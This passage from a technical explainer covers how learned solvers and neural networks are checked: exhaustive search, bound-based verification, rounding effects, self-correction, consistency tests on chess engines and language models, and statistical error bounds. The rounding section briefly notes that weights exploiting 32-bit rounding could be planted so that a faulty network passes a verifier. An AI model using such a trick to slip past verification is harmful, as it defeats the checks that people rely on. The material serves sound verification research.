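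For three items, Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 shortest routines and timed each of them. AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th in their basic test, which also included some hand-written code. For four items, their two-week search showed that no routine with 19 instructions works, so 20 is the minimum. In both searches they tested only orderings without ties, which they say is enough. The faulty routine that turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2 is a counterexample. It uses only instructions that their search allows and is as short as their shortest routines, so the 5,602 probably include some that fail on ties. The minimum of 20 still holds, because any routine that fails on an ordering without ties is wrong.

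Claims that no shorter program exists also depend on which instructions the search includes. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that a brute-force search had ruled out any program for three items with fewer than 17 instructions. Neri then published one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but uses other kinds of instruction. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs that only copy, compare and conditionally copy. (They count 11, because they leave out the six instructions that read and write memory.)

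### Learning from the cases that fail

*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exhaustive checker to reject faulty candidate protocols and to supply examples for further training. The task is to design protocols that let several computers reach the same decision even if some crash. In one version, atomic commit, each computer votes to commit or abort. All surviving computers must reach the same decision, which must be to abort if any computer voted to abort. The difficult case is a computer that crashes partway through sending its messages, because only some of the others receive its vote.

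A neural network proposes how each computer should respond to the messages it has received. The checker then runs the protocol from every combination of votes, with every pattern of lost messages that the permitted number of crashes could cause. If any run violates the requirements, the checker rejects the protocol. Hui and colleagues call a protocol useless if it works only 99.9% of the time. After a rejection, training uses the failing cases more often.

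With four computers and up to two crashes, the system found a correct atomic-commit protocol in seven of ten attempts, taking about 12.5 hours on average. A plain tree search with the same checker never found one. Hui and colleagues believe that the protocols for atomic commit are new. For at most one crash, one of them works as follows:

1. Every computer sends its vote to all the others. A computer that receives every vote, all of them "commit", chooses $a$. Any other computer chooses $b$.
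2. Every computer sends its choice. A computer commits if every message it receives is $a$, ignoring lost messages, and otherwise aborts.

The exhaustive check covers only the numbers of computers it was run on, at most four in these experiments. Hui and colleagues think eight to ten may be possible, but probably not a hundred. But this protocol is simple enough to justify by hand. If the crash happens in the first round, all surviving computers receive the same messages in the second and so make the same decision. If it happens later, everyone received all the votes in the first round, so all the messages in the second are the same. In both cases, a computer chooses $a$ only if nobody voted to abort. This argument holds for any number of computers, so the protocol can be justified in general, as a textbook algorithm is.

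### Bounds for networks with continuous inputs

A learned solver that multiplies and adds its inputs can treat 1, 3, 2 quite differently from 5, 900, 12, so testing one list per ordering is no longer enough. A verifier for such a network instead computes bounds on the output that hold for a whole region of inputs at once. Take a network with one input $x$ between $-2$ and 2 and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

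The function $\max(0,z)$, called ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and many networks use it as their nonlinear step. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a lower and an upper limit through each step. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $-1$ and 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove the claim. The upper bound of 2 requires $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$ for the same input, which is impossible because $h_1$ is 2 only at $x = 2$, where $h_2$ is 1.

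Linear relaxation keeps track of how both neurons depend on $x$ by bounding each of them with a straight line. On this interval, $h_1$ is never above $(x+2)/2$, the line that joins its two endpoints. And $h_2$ is never below $\alpha(x-1)$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x+2}{2} - \alpha(x-1) = \left(\tfrac12 - \alpha\right)x + 1 + \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is again 2, but with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the $x$ disappears and the bound is 1.5. Leading verifiers adjust slopes like $\alpha$ automatically to get the best bound they can. In this example, 1.5 is still too high.

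Branch-and-bound splits the region into parts and bounds each one separately. If $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0, so $y = 0$. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1$ is exactly $x$, and taking $\alpha = 1$ gives $y \le x - (x-1) = 1$. Both bounds are below 1.2, which proves the claim for every real number between $-2$ and 2. A claim that $y$ never exceeds 0.9 would be false, so splitting could not prove it, and the verifier could report $x = 1.5$, where $y = 1$, as a counterexample.

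Larger networks are harder to verify because many neurons can be either zero or positive within the region. In the worst case, each such neuron doubles the number of parts to check, so a verifier may run out of time and return "unknown".

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

A classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The networks output steering advice, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

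Researchers have held an annual competition for such verifiers since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks; 186 of the questions come from ACAS Xu. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In some questions about it, only one pixel can change, while in others all 150,528 input values can change slightly. A question about one pixel may be fairly easy even for a network this large, because the change barely affects most neurons. Difficulty also depends on the type of network. The competition's two vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each, because their designers shrank them to make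 verification feasible. Today's language models are many times larger than any of these networks.

A tool must supply an input that anyone can run through the network when it reports that a property fails, but it supplies no certificate when it reports that the property holds. In the second case it is like a SAT solver that prints only "unsatisfiable". The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

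A user who relies on a "holds" result therefore has to trust the verifier's code and method. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Another tool, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and optimisation, and if it finds none, it can report that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs.

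### A robust answer can still be wrong

Many of the competition's questions about image classifiers concern robustness, which means that small changes to an image must not change the network's label. Robustness does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers label only 59.8% and 62.2% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving them robust would not raise those figures. If a person has checked the label of one photograph, a robustness proof usefully extends that label to nearly identical images, but it provides no information about other photographs.

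For some computational problems, a verifier can check something closer to correctness. One group of networks in the competition predicts where a record sits in a sorted database, much as some learned sorting methods predict each item's position. The verifier tries to prove that the prediction error stays within a limit, which the database needs to find the record quickly.

Other learned models propose settings for power stations and transmission lines. The verifier has to bound how far these settings can violate physical and operating limits when demand varies within a given range. A proof would show that the settings come close to meeting these limits, but not that they are the cheapest.

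Both cases require a specification written as mathematical constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Nobody can write one for correctly completing a table of film ratings, because the visible ratings may not determine the missing ones. A verifier could prove that a network's completed table changes little when one rating changes, but the table could still be wrong. Proving that such a network is accurate on average is a separate problem, which requires a probability distribution over the true complete tables.

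### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proof for the two-neuron network treats $x$ as a real number, but computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the simple example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format can't represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it down. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 in both formats.

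Rounding can make a valid proof about a network wrong for the version that a company runs. Suppose a network adds $2^{24}$ to its input in one layer and subtracts it in the next. Over the real numbers, the output equals the input, so we can prove that the output is at least 1 whenever the input is. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so an input of 1 produces an output of 0. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but someone could insert them deliberately to get a faulty network past a verifier.

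Over the real numbers, the common activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof over the real numbers that a network's output never falls when an input rises could therefore be false for the running program.

Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, counterexamples must meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but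 the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle borderline cases, which can still depend on how a program rounds.

A verifier can allow for rounding by making its bounds slightly wider at every step. PyRAT, which came third, offers bounds that account for rounding on ordinary processors. The bounds must cover the number format and order of operations that the user's own machine will use. The conclusion of a proof that ignores rounding still holds if the possible rounding error is known to be much smaller than the proof's margin. In the two-neuron example, the largest output is 1 and the limit is 1.2, so ordinary rounding can't push the output past the limit.

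Engineers can also apply general software verifiers to the code that runs the network, including its rounding. But these tools don't scale well to large networks, so engineers often use proofs about real numbers or rely on testing alone. AlphaDev's integer routines avoid the rounding problem because the 13 tests run the actual instructions, and copying an integer involves no rounding.

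## Testing a model's answers against one another

Checkers, output bounds and the 13 tests for AlphaDev's routines all need a specification that applies to one answer at a time. Nobody has a usable specification of this kind for the value of a chess position or for a missing film rating. But we often know how the correct answers to several inputs must be related, and a user can test whether a model's answers fit that relation. For some mathematical functions, the relation is strong enough to recover the right value even when the program gets it wrong.

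### Recovering the right answer from a faulty program

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, worked out how to do this. Take the function $f(x) = 7x \bmod 101$, which multiplies a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by the prime 101. For every $x$ and $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r),$$

where the addition and subtraction are also modulo 101.

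Suppose a program $P$ computes this function correctly everywhere except at 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. Running it again at 20 gives 0 every time. But a user can pick a random $r$, say 50, and run the program at $20 + r = 70$ and at $r = 50$. It returns 86 and 47, and the difference is 39, the right answer. This method fails only if $r$ is 0 or 20, because then one of the two queries is 20.

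The general argument is just as short. If $r$ is uniformly random, then so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ is. If $P$ errs on 1% of inputs, each query therefore hits an error with probability 1%, and at least one of the two does so with probability at most 2%. (The two queries are related, but adding their probabilities doesn't require independence.) Now repeat this with five independent values of $r$ and take the most common result. It can be wrong only if at least three of the five attempts fail, which has probability at most

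$$10(0.02)^3(0.98)^2 + 5(0.02)^4(0.98) + (0.02)^5 \approx 0.000078,$$

or about once in 13,000. This bound holds for every input, including those on which $P$ always errs. Self-correction thus turns a low average error rate into confidence in a particular answer, at the cost of ten runs of the program.

The method assumes that the function satisfies an identity of this kind and that the program has a low error rate on uniformly random inputs. The second assumption is easy to overlook with a trained network. If its developers trained and tested it on small numbers, a user who wants $f(3)$ still has to query it at random numbers from the whole range, where it may be much less accurate.

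*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) lists integer multiplication, exponentiation modulo a number, and matrix multiplication over a finite field among the functions with suitable identities. To correct a product modulo some number, for example, a user splits each factor into two random parts and uses the program to multiply each part of one factor by each part of the other. If the program errs on at most one input in 16, all four products are right with probability at least three quarters, and a vote over enough repetitions makes the result as reliable as the user likes.

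Self-testing establishes the low error rate without a second program to compare with. For the multiplication example, the tester picks random $x$ and $y$ and checks whether $P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y)$. A program that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on most inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a program that computes $8x$ or always returns 0 passes every time. So the tester also checks whether $P(z+1) = P(z) + 7$ at random points $z$, a test that both of those programs fail.

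Warmbrand gives a tester for modular multiplication that very probably passes any program with an error rate below 1 in 864 and very probably rejects any with an error rate above 1 in 16. Between those rates it may do either. To be 99.9% sure of the verdict, the tester runs the first check about 9,600 times and the second about 265 times, regardless of the size of the domain. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, prove that the number of checks also needn't grow with the size of the inputs when a program multiplies ordinary integers by a fixed number. About 800 checks are enough to catch, with probability at least three quarters, a program that errs on one input in eight, whether the inputs have 16 binary digits or 1,000.

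### Searching for identities by machine

A randomised self-reduction is an identity that expresses $f(x)$ in terms of the values of $f$ at several points, each uniformly random on its own. For about 40 years, experts derived these identities by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bitween, a system that automates the search. Bitween evaluates a program at random $x$ and $r$ and at related points such as $x+r$ and $x-r$. It forms products of these values and uses regression to look for a combination with few terms that fits every sample. It then rounds the coefficients to simple fractions, and a computer algebra system checks the resulting identity.

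With five standard query points, Bitween found identities for 43 of 80 mathematical functions. It found them for 64 when a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could propose other points and call the regression and checking tools. For $f(x) = e^{x^2}$, for instance, the standard points yielded no identity, but the model found that $f(x)f(y) = f(\sqrt{x^2+y^2})$. Without the tools, the same model found identities for about 51 functions and returned 172 properties that the algebra system could not confirm, compared with 26 when it had the tools.

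One of the discoveries is the first known randomised self-reduction for the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. If $s$ is the sigmoid's value at $x+r$ and $t$ its value at $r$, then

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{s(1-t)}{s + t - 2st}.$$

We can check the identity at $x = \ln 2$ and $r = \ln 3$, where $\sigma(x) = \tfrac23$, $t = \tfrac34$ and $s = \sigma(\ln 6) = \tfrac67$. The numerator is $\tfrac67 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac{3}{14}$, the denominator is $\tfrac{24}{28} + \tfrac{21}{28} - \tfrac{36}{28} = \tfrac{9}{28}$, and their ratio is $\tfrac23$, which matches $\sigma(x)$. The identity is easier to understand if we read $\sigma(x)$ as a probability. Its odds, $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x))$, are $e^x$, so the formula divides the odds at $x+r$ by the odds at $r$ to get the odds at $x$. Here that gives $6/3 = 2$, the odds for a probability of $\tfrac23$.

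An exact identity doesn't guarantee that self-correction will work well for a function on the real numbers. If $x$ and $r$ both lie between $-10$ and 10, then $x+r$ can lie anywhere between $-20$ and 20, and its distribution depends on $x$. Small errors can also grow. Suppose a network computes the sigmoid to within 0.0001, and we use the identity with $x = 0$ and $r = 10$. If the network's value for $\sigma(x+r)$ is 0.0001 too low, the formula returns about 0.24 instead of 0.5. The self-correction arguments for exact arithmetic assume that most answers are exactly right, but a learned solver's answers are usually all slightly wrong.

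Identities that use more queries also require more accurate programs. Erata and colleagues cite Richard Lipton's 1989 result that a polynomial of degree $d$, in arithmetic modulo a large enough prime, has an identity with $d+1$ queries. If the program's error rate is 1%, an attempt for a polynomial of degree 9 fails with probability up to 10%, which a vote over repeated attempts easily corrects. At degree 49 the bound reaches 50%, and a vote is no longer guaranteed to give the correct answer.

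All 80 functions in the benchmark have formulas, so an algebra system could confirm the identities. The best completion of a table and the value of a chess position have no such formula, and nobody knows how to compute either from the answers to other, randomly chosen instances of the same problem.

### Consistency checks on a chess engine

Much weaker relations can still expose errors. Fluri and colleagues give the general form of a consistency check as

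$$A(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Longrightarrow\; B(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Here $A$ is a relation between inputs and $B$ is a relation between answers, and people can check both. Testers must choose them so that whenever $A$ holds, the correct answers satisfy $B$, even if nobody knows what those answers are. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. For example, a network might read formulas and output only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". If it outputs "unsatisfiable" for a formula but "satisfiable" for the same formula with an extra clause, at least one answer is wrong, because an extra clause can't create a solution.

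The main experiment in Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from $-1$, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. To do this it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, here 400 positions (or "nodes") per rating. The rules of chess supply three exact relations, and the engine's own advice supplies an approximate one:

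- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change who is winning.
- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value.
- **Position mirroring:** giving each player the other's position, with the rest of the game state adjusted to match, doesn't change the value for the player to move.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the engine's own best move should barely change its rating.

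The positions for three of the tests came from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the researchers generated them at random. These are the percentages of positions for which the ratings differed by more than a given amount:

| Relation | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
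| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The rows aren't quite comparable. For board transformations, the figure is the largest difference across several versions of the same board, which gives more opportunities for a violation. Large violations are still rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions. Some violations matter in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

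More search reduces violations, but slowly. When the engine searched a single node, 11.2% of its recommended moves changed the rating by more than 0.25. This fell to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes took eight times as much work and made violations three to seven times rarer, depending on their size.

Testing random positions also understates how often a deliberate search can find large failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that starts from 1,000 random positions and keeps those whose rating changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. Against a version of Leela with 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found rating differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.01% of random positions. It found fewer small differences than random search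 because it was looking for large ones. The algorithm needed only the engine's ratings, not its weights, so anyone who can query a model could run a similar search.

Méndez and colleagues had reported many violations in Stockfish, another leading engine. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* but found that they depended heavily on the test conditions. In the original experiment, Stockfish searched only ten half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random. With a search depth of 20 and 21,000 positions from real games, violations were much rarer, and large ones nearly disappeared. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the ratings always agreed once the search was deep enough.

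Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so a limited search explores different continuations. They therefore call the discrepancies a feature of the search, not a bug. This is reasonable for the developers, who have no faulty line of code to repair, but less reassuring for a user who has only one of the two ratings, since the original and reflected positions should be rated the same. Tests are therefore more useful when they run a model with the settings and kinds of input that its users have.

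Language models do far worse than chess engines on the same relations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from late 2025 to rate 500 pawnless positions and their 180-degree rotations. Only one of the models reasoned before answering. A pair counted as consistent if its two ratings differed by no more than three pawns, about the value of a knight. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of the pairs and the worst on 1.6%. The models often refused to rate a rotated position because it was supposedly illegal. In 818 of these refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

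The same experiment shows how an average can hide such failures. The average difference included only pairs in which a model gave both boards ordinary ratings. GPT-5.1 had the largest average on rotated boards, more than 25 pawns, but that average covered 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average was less than half as large but covered only 32 pairs. In the rest, DeepSeek gave no answer or reported a forced checkmate for at least one board. Averaging only the answered pairs therefore favours a model that fails by not answering, and Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs.

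### What follows from a violation or a pass

A violation of an exact relation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. For numerical answers, it also gives a minimum size for the error. If two positions have the same true value and their ratings differ by $d$, at least one rating is off by at least $d/2$. About 280 of the 400,000 mirrored pairs (0.07%) differed by more than 0.1, so at least that many of Leela's 800,000 ratings in that test were off by more than 0.05. The true number could be far higher, because two ratings with the same error don't differ.

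But a violation doesn't identify which answer is wrong, which limits its use for judging a single answer. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, built checks for school mathematics problems from a model's own written reasoning. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and the rest sell at \$2 each. The right answer is \$18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered \$82. The arithmetic is correct, so checking each step finds no error. The test turns the steps into a small program, changes the price to \$5, and runs the program, which gives \$205. When given the changed problem, the model answers \$450. The two answers differ, so the test rejects the original answer.

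This test rejected 81.4% of the answers that came from a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of the correct answers. If the written method is right, a disagreement means that the model got the changed problem wrong, which is not evidence against its answer to the original. The model was LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that solved only 28% of the problems, so a better model would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even a correct rejection did not supply the right answer, and asking again fixed only 12.3% of wrong answers. In self-correction, the identity produces the right value.

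Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A chess engine that rates every position as 0 satisfies all four of the relations for Leela, just as a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Developers can also build the relations into a model. If an engine averages its ratings over all eight orientations of a pawnless board, its rating will never change when the board is rotated or reflected, even if that rating is badly wrong.

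*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measures how often consistent answers are wrong. The study put professional finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with up to ten variations of each question, made by changes such as rewording it, reordering the options or translating it. The models answered the original question wrongly in 8.7% of the 23,170 groups of related questions. The error rate was 5.8% in groups with highly consistent answers and 34% in the others, so inconsistency was a strong warning. But 60% of all the errors were in the consistent groups, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

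Comparing the two models would not remove these errors, because they were wrong together about 3.5 times as often as if their errors were independent. The experiment covers only finance, and consistency may be a better or worse guide in other fields. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an experiment on questions about common misconceptions, where consistency under rewording had little or no correlation with accuracy.

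A pass counts for even less if developers have optimised a model to pass. Fluri and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 forecast future events. Its probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. When they instructed the model to consider both questions together, this fell to 2.9%, but its forecasts for reworded questions and its conditional probabilities became slightly less consistent. One prompt on one model is limited evidence, but it suggests that fixing one kind of inconsistency does not necessarily make the underlying forecasts more coherent. Testers should therefore keep some relations out of training, as they do with some examples.

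### Relations for completing a table

Matrix completion needs such tests because the user can't check the missing entries individually. If we assume that the hidden table has a known low rank, several relations follow:

- If we reorder the rows or columns of the visible table, the right completion changes only by the same reordering.
- If we multiply the whole table by a non-zero number, every missing entry changes by the same factor.
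- If we multiply just one row by a non-zero number, the missing entries in that row change by the same factor and all others stay the same. This works because rescaling a row doesn't change the rank.

Nuclear-norm minimisation is a good test case because we already know an instance on which it fails. Given a table with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, ?)$ and a hidden matrix of rank 1, it fills the gap with 1 instead of 4. Swapping the rows doesn't reveal the mistake, because the method still fills the gap with 1. Doubling the whole table doesn't reveal it either, because the method's answer also doubles, to 2. But if we double only the second row, to get $(1, 2)$ and $(4, ?)$, the answer should double and the method still returns 1. So we can tell that at least one of the two answers is wrong without knowing the hidden matrix. Here both are wrong, since the correct values are 4 and 8.

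Anyone testing the network that Gopalani and colleagues trained on 7-by-7 tables also has to consider what the training data contained. Their generator makes each table from two matrices with independent random entries between $-1$ and 1, so reordering the rows, or changing all the signs in one row, produces a table that was just as likely to occur in training. But doubling a row can produce entries larger than any in the training data. The correct answers still satisfy the relation in that case, but a violation may show only that the network does badly on such large numbers.

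All these relations miss errors that change in the same way as the input. An extreme example is the same network early in training. After 4,000 steps, it copied the visible entries and predicted roughly 0 for every missing one. A solver that did this with exact zeros would pass every test in the list, because zeros stay zeros under any reordering or rescaling. Yet the network had learned nothing about the missing entries, since its mean squared error on them was 0.224, about the same as their variance of $2/9$.

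By the end of training, this error had fallen to about 0.013. But the finished network has a separate learned vector for each of the 49 positions in the table, and scrambling these vectors raised the error to 0.57. Its design doesn't force it to treat all rows alike, so swapping rows may well change its completions slightly. Ranking the two versions by consistency alone could therefore put the useless one above the finished one.

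A user can catch the early version by hiding a visible entry and comparing the prediction with it, as a film service can do with known ratings. This tests the prediction against a true answer rather than checking consistency, and it works only if the remaining entries determine the hidden one. If the visible entries allow several completions, a solver can return a wrong one that still satisfies every relation. Learned physics simulators have a similar problem with conservation laws, since a simulated fluid can keep the right total energy and still flow the wrong way.

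A user could also apply these relations to self-correction by reordering a table in many random ways, running the network on each version, undoing the reordering and averaging the results. This would reduce errors that depend on a row's position, but it lacks the guarantee that self-correction has for multiplication. That guarantee depended on $x + r$ being uniformly random for every $x$, so that a difficult input led to ordinary queries. Reordering a table only produces other versions of the same table. If the network fails on some peculiar type of table, it may fail on all 25 million ways of arranging the rows and columns, and then no average or vote over them will give the right answer.

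## Statistical bounds on how often a model is wrong

Someone who cannot check or correct a network's individual answers may still be able to estimate how often they are wrong. This requires instances with known answers, such as tables in which the tester has hidden some entries. The resulting error rate applies to a test distribution $D$ and does not show whether a particular answer is correct.

### What a clean run of tests proves

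Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of the instances in $D$. It passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the model passes them all, we can rule out every $p$ that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 3{,}000$ tests and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000. If the true error rate were above 0.1%, the model would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this model's error rate is below the limit.

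Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% changes $\ln 20$ to $\ln 1{,}000$, about 6.9, so the tester needs only a little over twice as many tests. But the number of tests grows in proportion to $1/p$, so certifying at most one failure in a billion at 95% confidence takes three billion tests without a failure. If each reference solution takes 2.2 seconds, like the numerical solutions in the original FNO comparison, computing them all on one machine takes more than 200 years.

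Most models fail some tests. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the exact upper limit on the error rate for this case. If a model fails $k$ of $n$ tests, the limit is the largest error rate $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is at least 5%. One of the networks that Amit and colleagues trained to find greatest common divisors answered 998 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, so its observed error rate is 0.2% and the upper limit is about 0.63%.

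The argument works for a network of any size, whatever procedure it follows. But the tests must be independent draws from $D$, and the developers must fix the model before they see the results. If they try 20 versions on the same 3,000 instances and release one that made no errors, that version may have been lucky. To allow for this, they can give each version a twentieth of the permitted 5%, which replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 400$ and doubles the limit to 0.2%.

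### Bounds from the training data

When labelled instances are scarce, developers may not want to set thousands of them aside for testing. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds they can compute from the training data. The training error alone doesn't bound the error on new instances, because a network could memorise every training answer and fail on everything else. A generalisation bound adds a penalty to the training error for how far the network could have adapted to its training set.

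In PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the penalty compares two probability distributions over networks. Someone must choose the prior $P$ before seeing the training data, but can choose the posterior $Q$ afterwards. Bazinet and colleagues give this version for error rates: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training instances, every $Q$ satisfies

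$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\,R(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\,\hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the error rate of network $h$ on $D$, and $\hat R(h)$ is its error rate on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over networks drawn from $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ and $P$ are equal and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks that are unlikely under $P$.

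For a numerical case, take a network with a million weights. Let $P$ add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the starting weights, and let $Q$ add the same noise to the trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by $2\sigma^2$. If training moved every weight by $0.1\sigma$, this comes to $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 / 2 = 5{,}000$. With 60,000 training instances and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 9.2, so the penalty is

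$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000 + 9.2}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.204.$$

If the noisy networks get 1% of the training instances wrong, the bound is 21.4%. For comparison, if a network got 1% of 10,000 held-out instances wrong, the ordinary test bound would be about 1.2%.

More noise makes the divergence smaller, but it also makes the networks less accurate. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping Parameter Space* that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced one image classifier's accuracy to 67%. The inequality also applies to an average over noisy networks, whereas users normally run the network without noise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that many of the best-known results have this limitation.

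A related bound measures a network's complexity by the length of its description. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the form in which $L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)$ replaces the numerator under the square root, where $L$ is that length in bits. Writing out a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits. With 60,000 training instances, the penalty is then about 13.6, and researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. Compressing the network to 1,000 bytes would reduce the penalty to about 0.215, but the bound would then apply to the compressed network.

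Recent bounds for unmodified networks are much tighter, though still far above the measured error rates. For a network that misreads 0.5% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, Bazinet and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 1.8%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Göring and colleagues obtained 12.4% for a network with 4.3% test error. With 100 classes, the best bound was 44.6%, for a network with 19.4% test error.

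Much of the strength of these results comes from held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues use the fact that a network can be wrong only if a second model is also wrong or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the second model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. For their tightest bounds, they trained the second model on a random part of the training data and tested it on the rest. Göring and colleagues also trained copies of the network on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) similarly describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

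The disagreement argument is useful for solvers because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a slow textbook method errs on at most 1% of instances and a network disagrees with it on at most 2%, the network errs on at most 3%. But this bound can never be lower than the textbook method's, so the argument can't show that the network is better.

Bounds from training data can also help explain why very large networks do well on new data. Qiu and colleagues describe a language model by recording how a stronger "teacher" model selected training text from the language model's own samples. This record can be much shorter than a list of the weights. The method gave the best bounds so far for language models with around a billion parameters, and the bounds improved as the models and their training sets grew together. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better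 With Scale* (2025), which had the previous best bounds, found the same trend. Both papers bound the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, not the share of questions that a model answers wrongly.

### When fresh instances are free

A program can often produce new instances for a learned solver together with their answers, whereas a person has to label each new photograph. The generator that Gopalani and colleagues used can make millions of new 7-by-7 tables, always with a record of the entries it hid. For sorting, a random list is enough, because a program can check the output.

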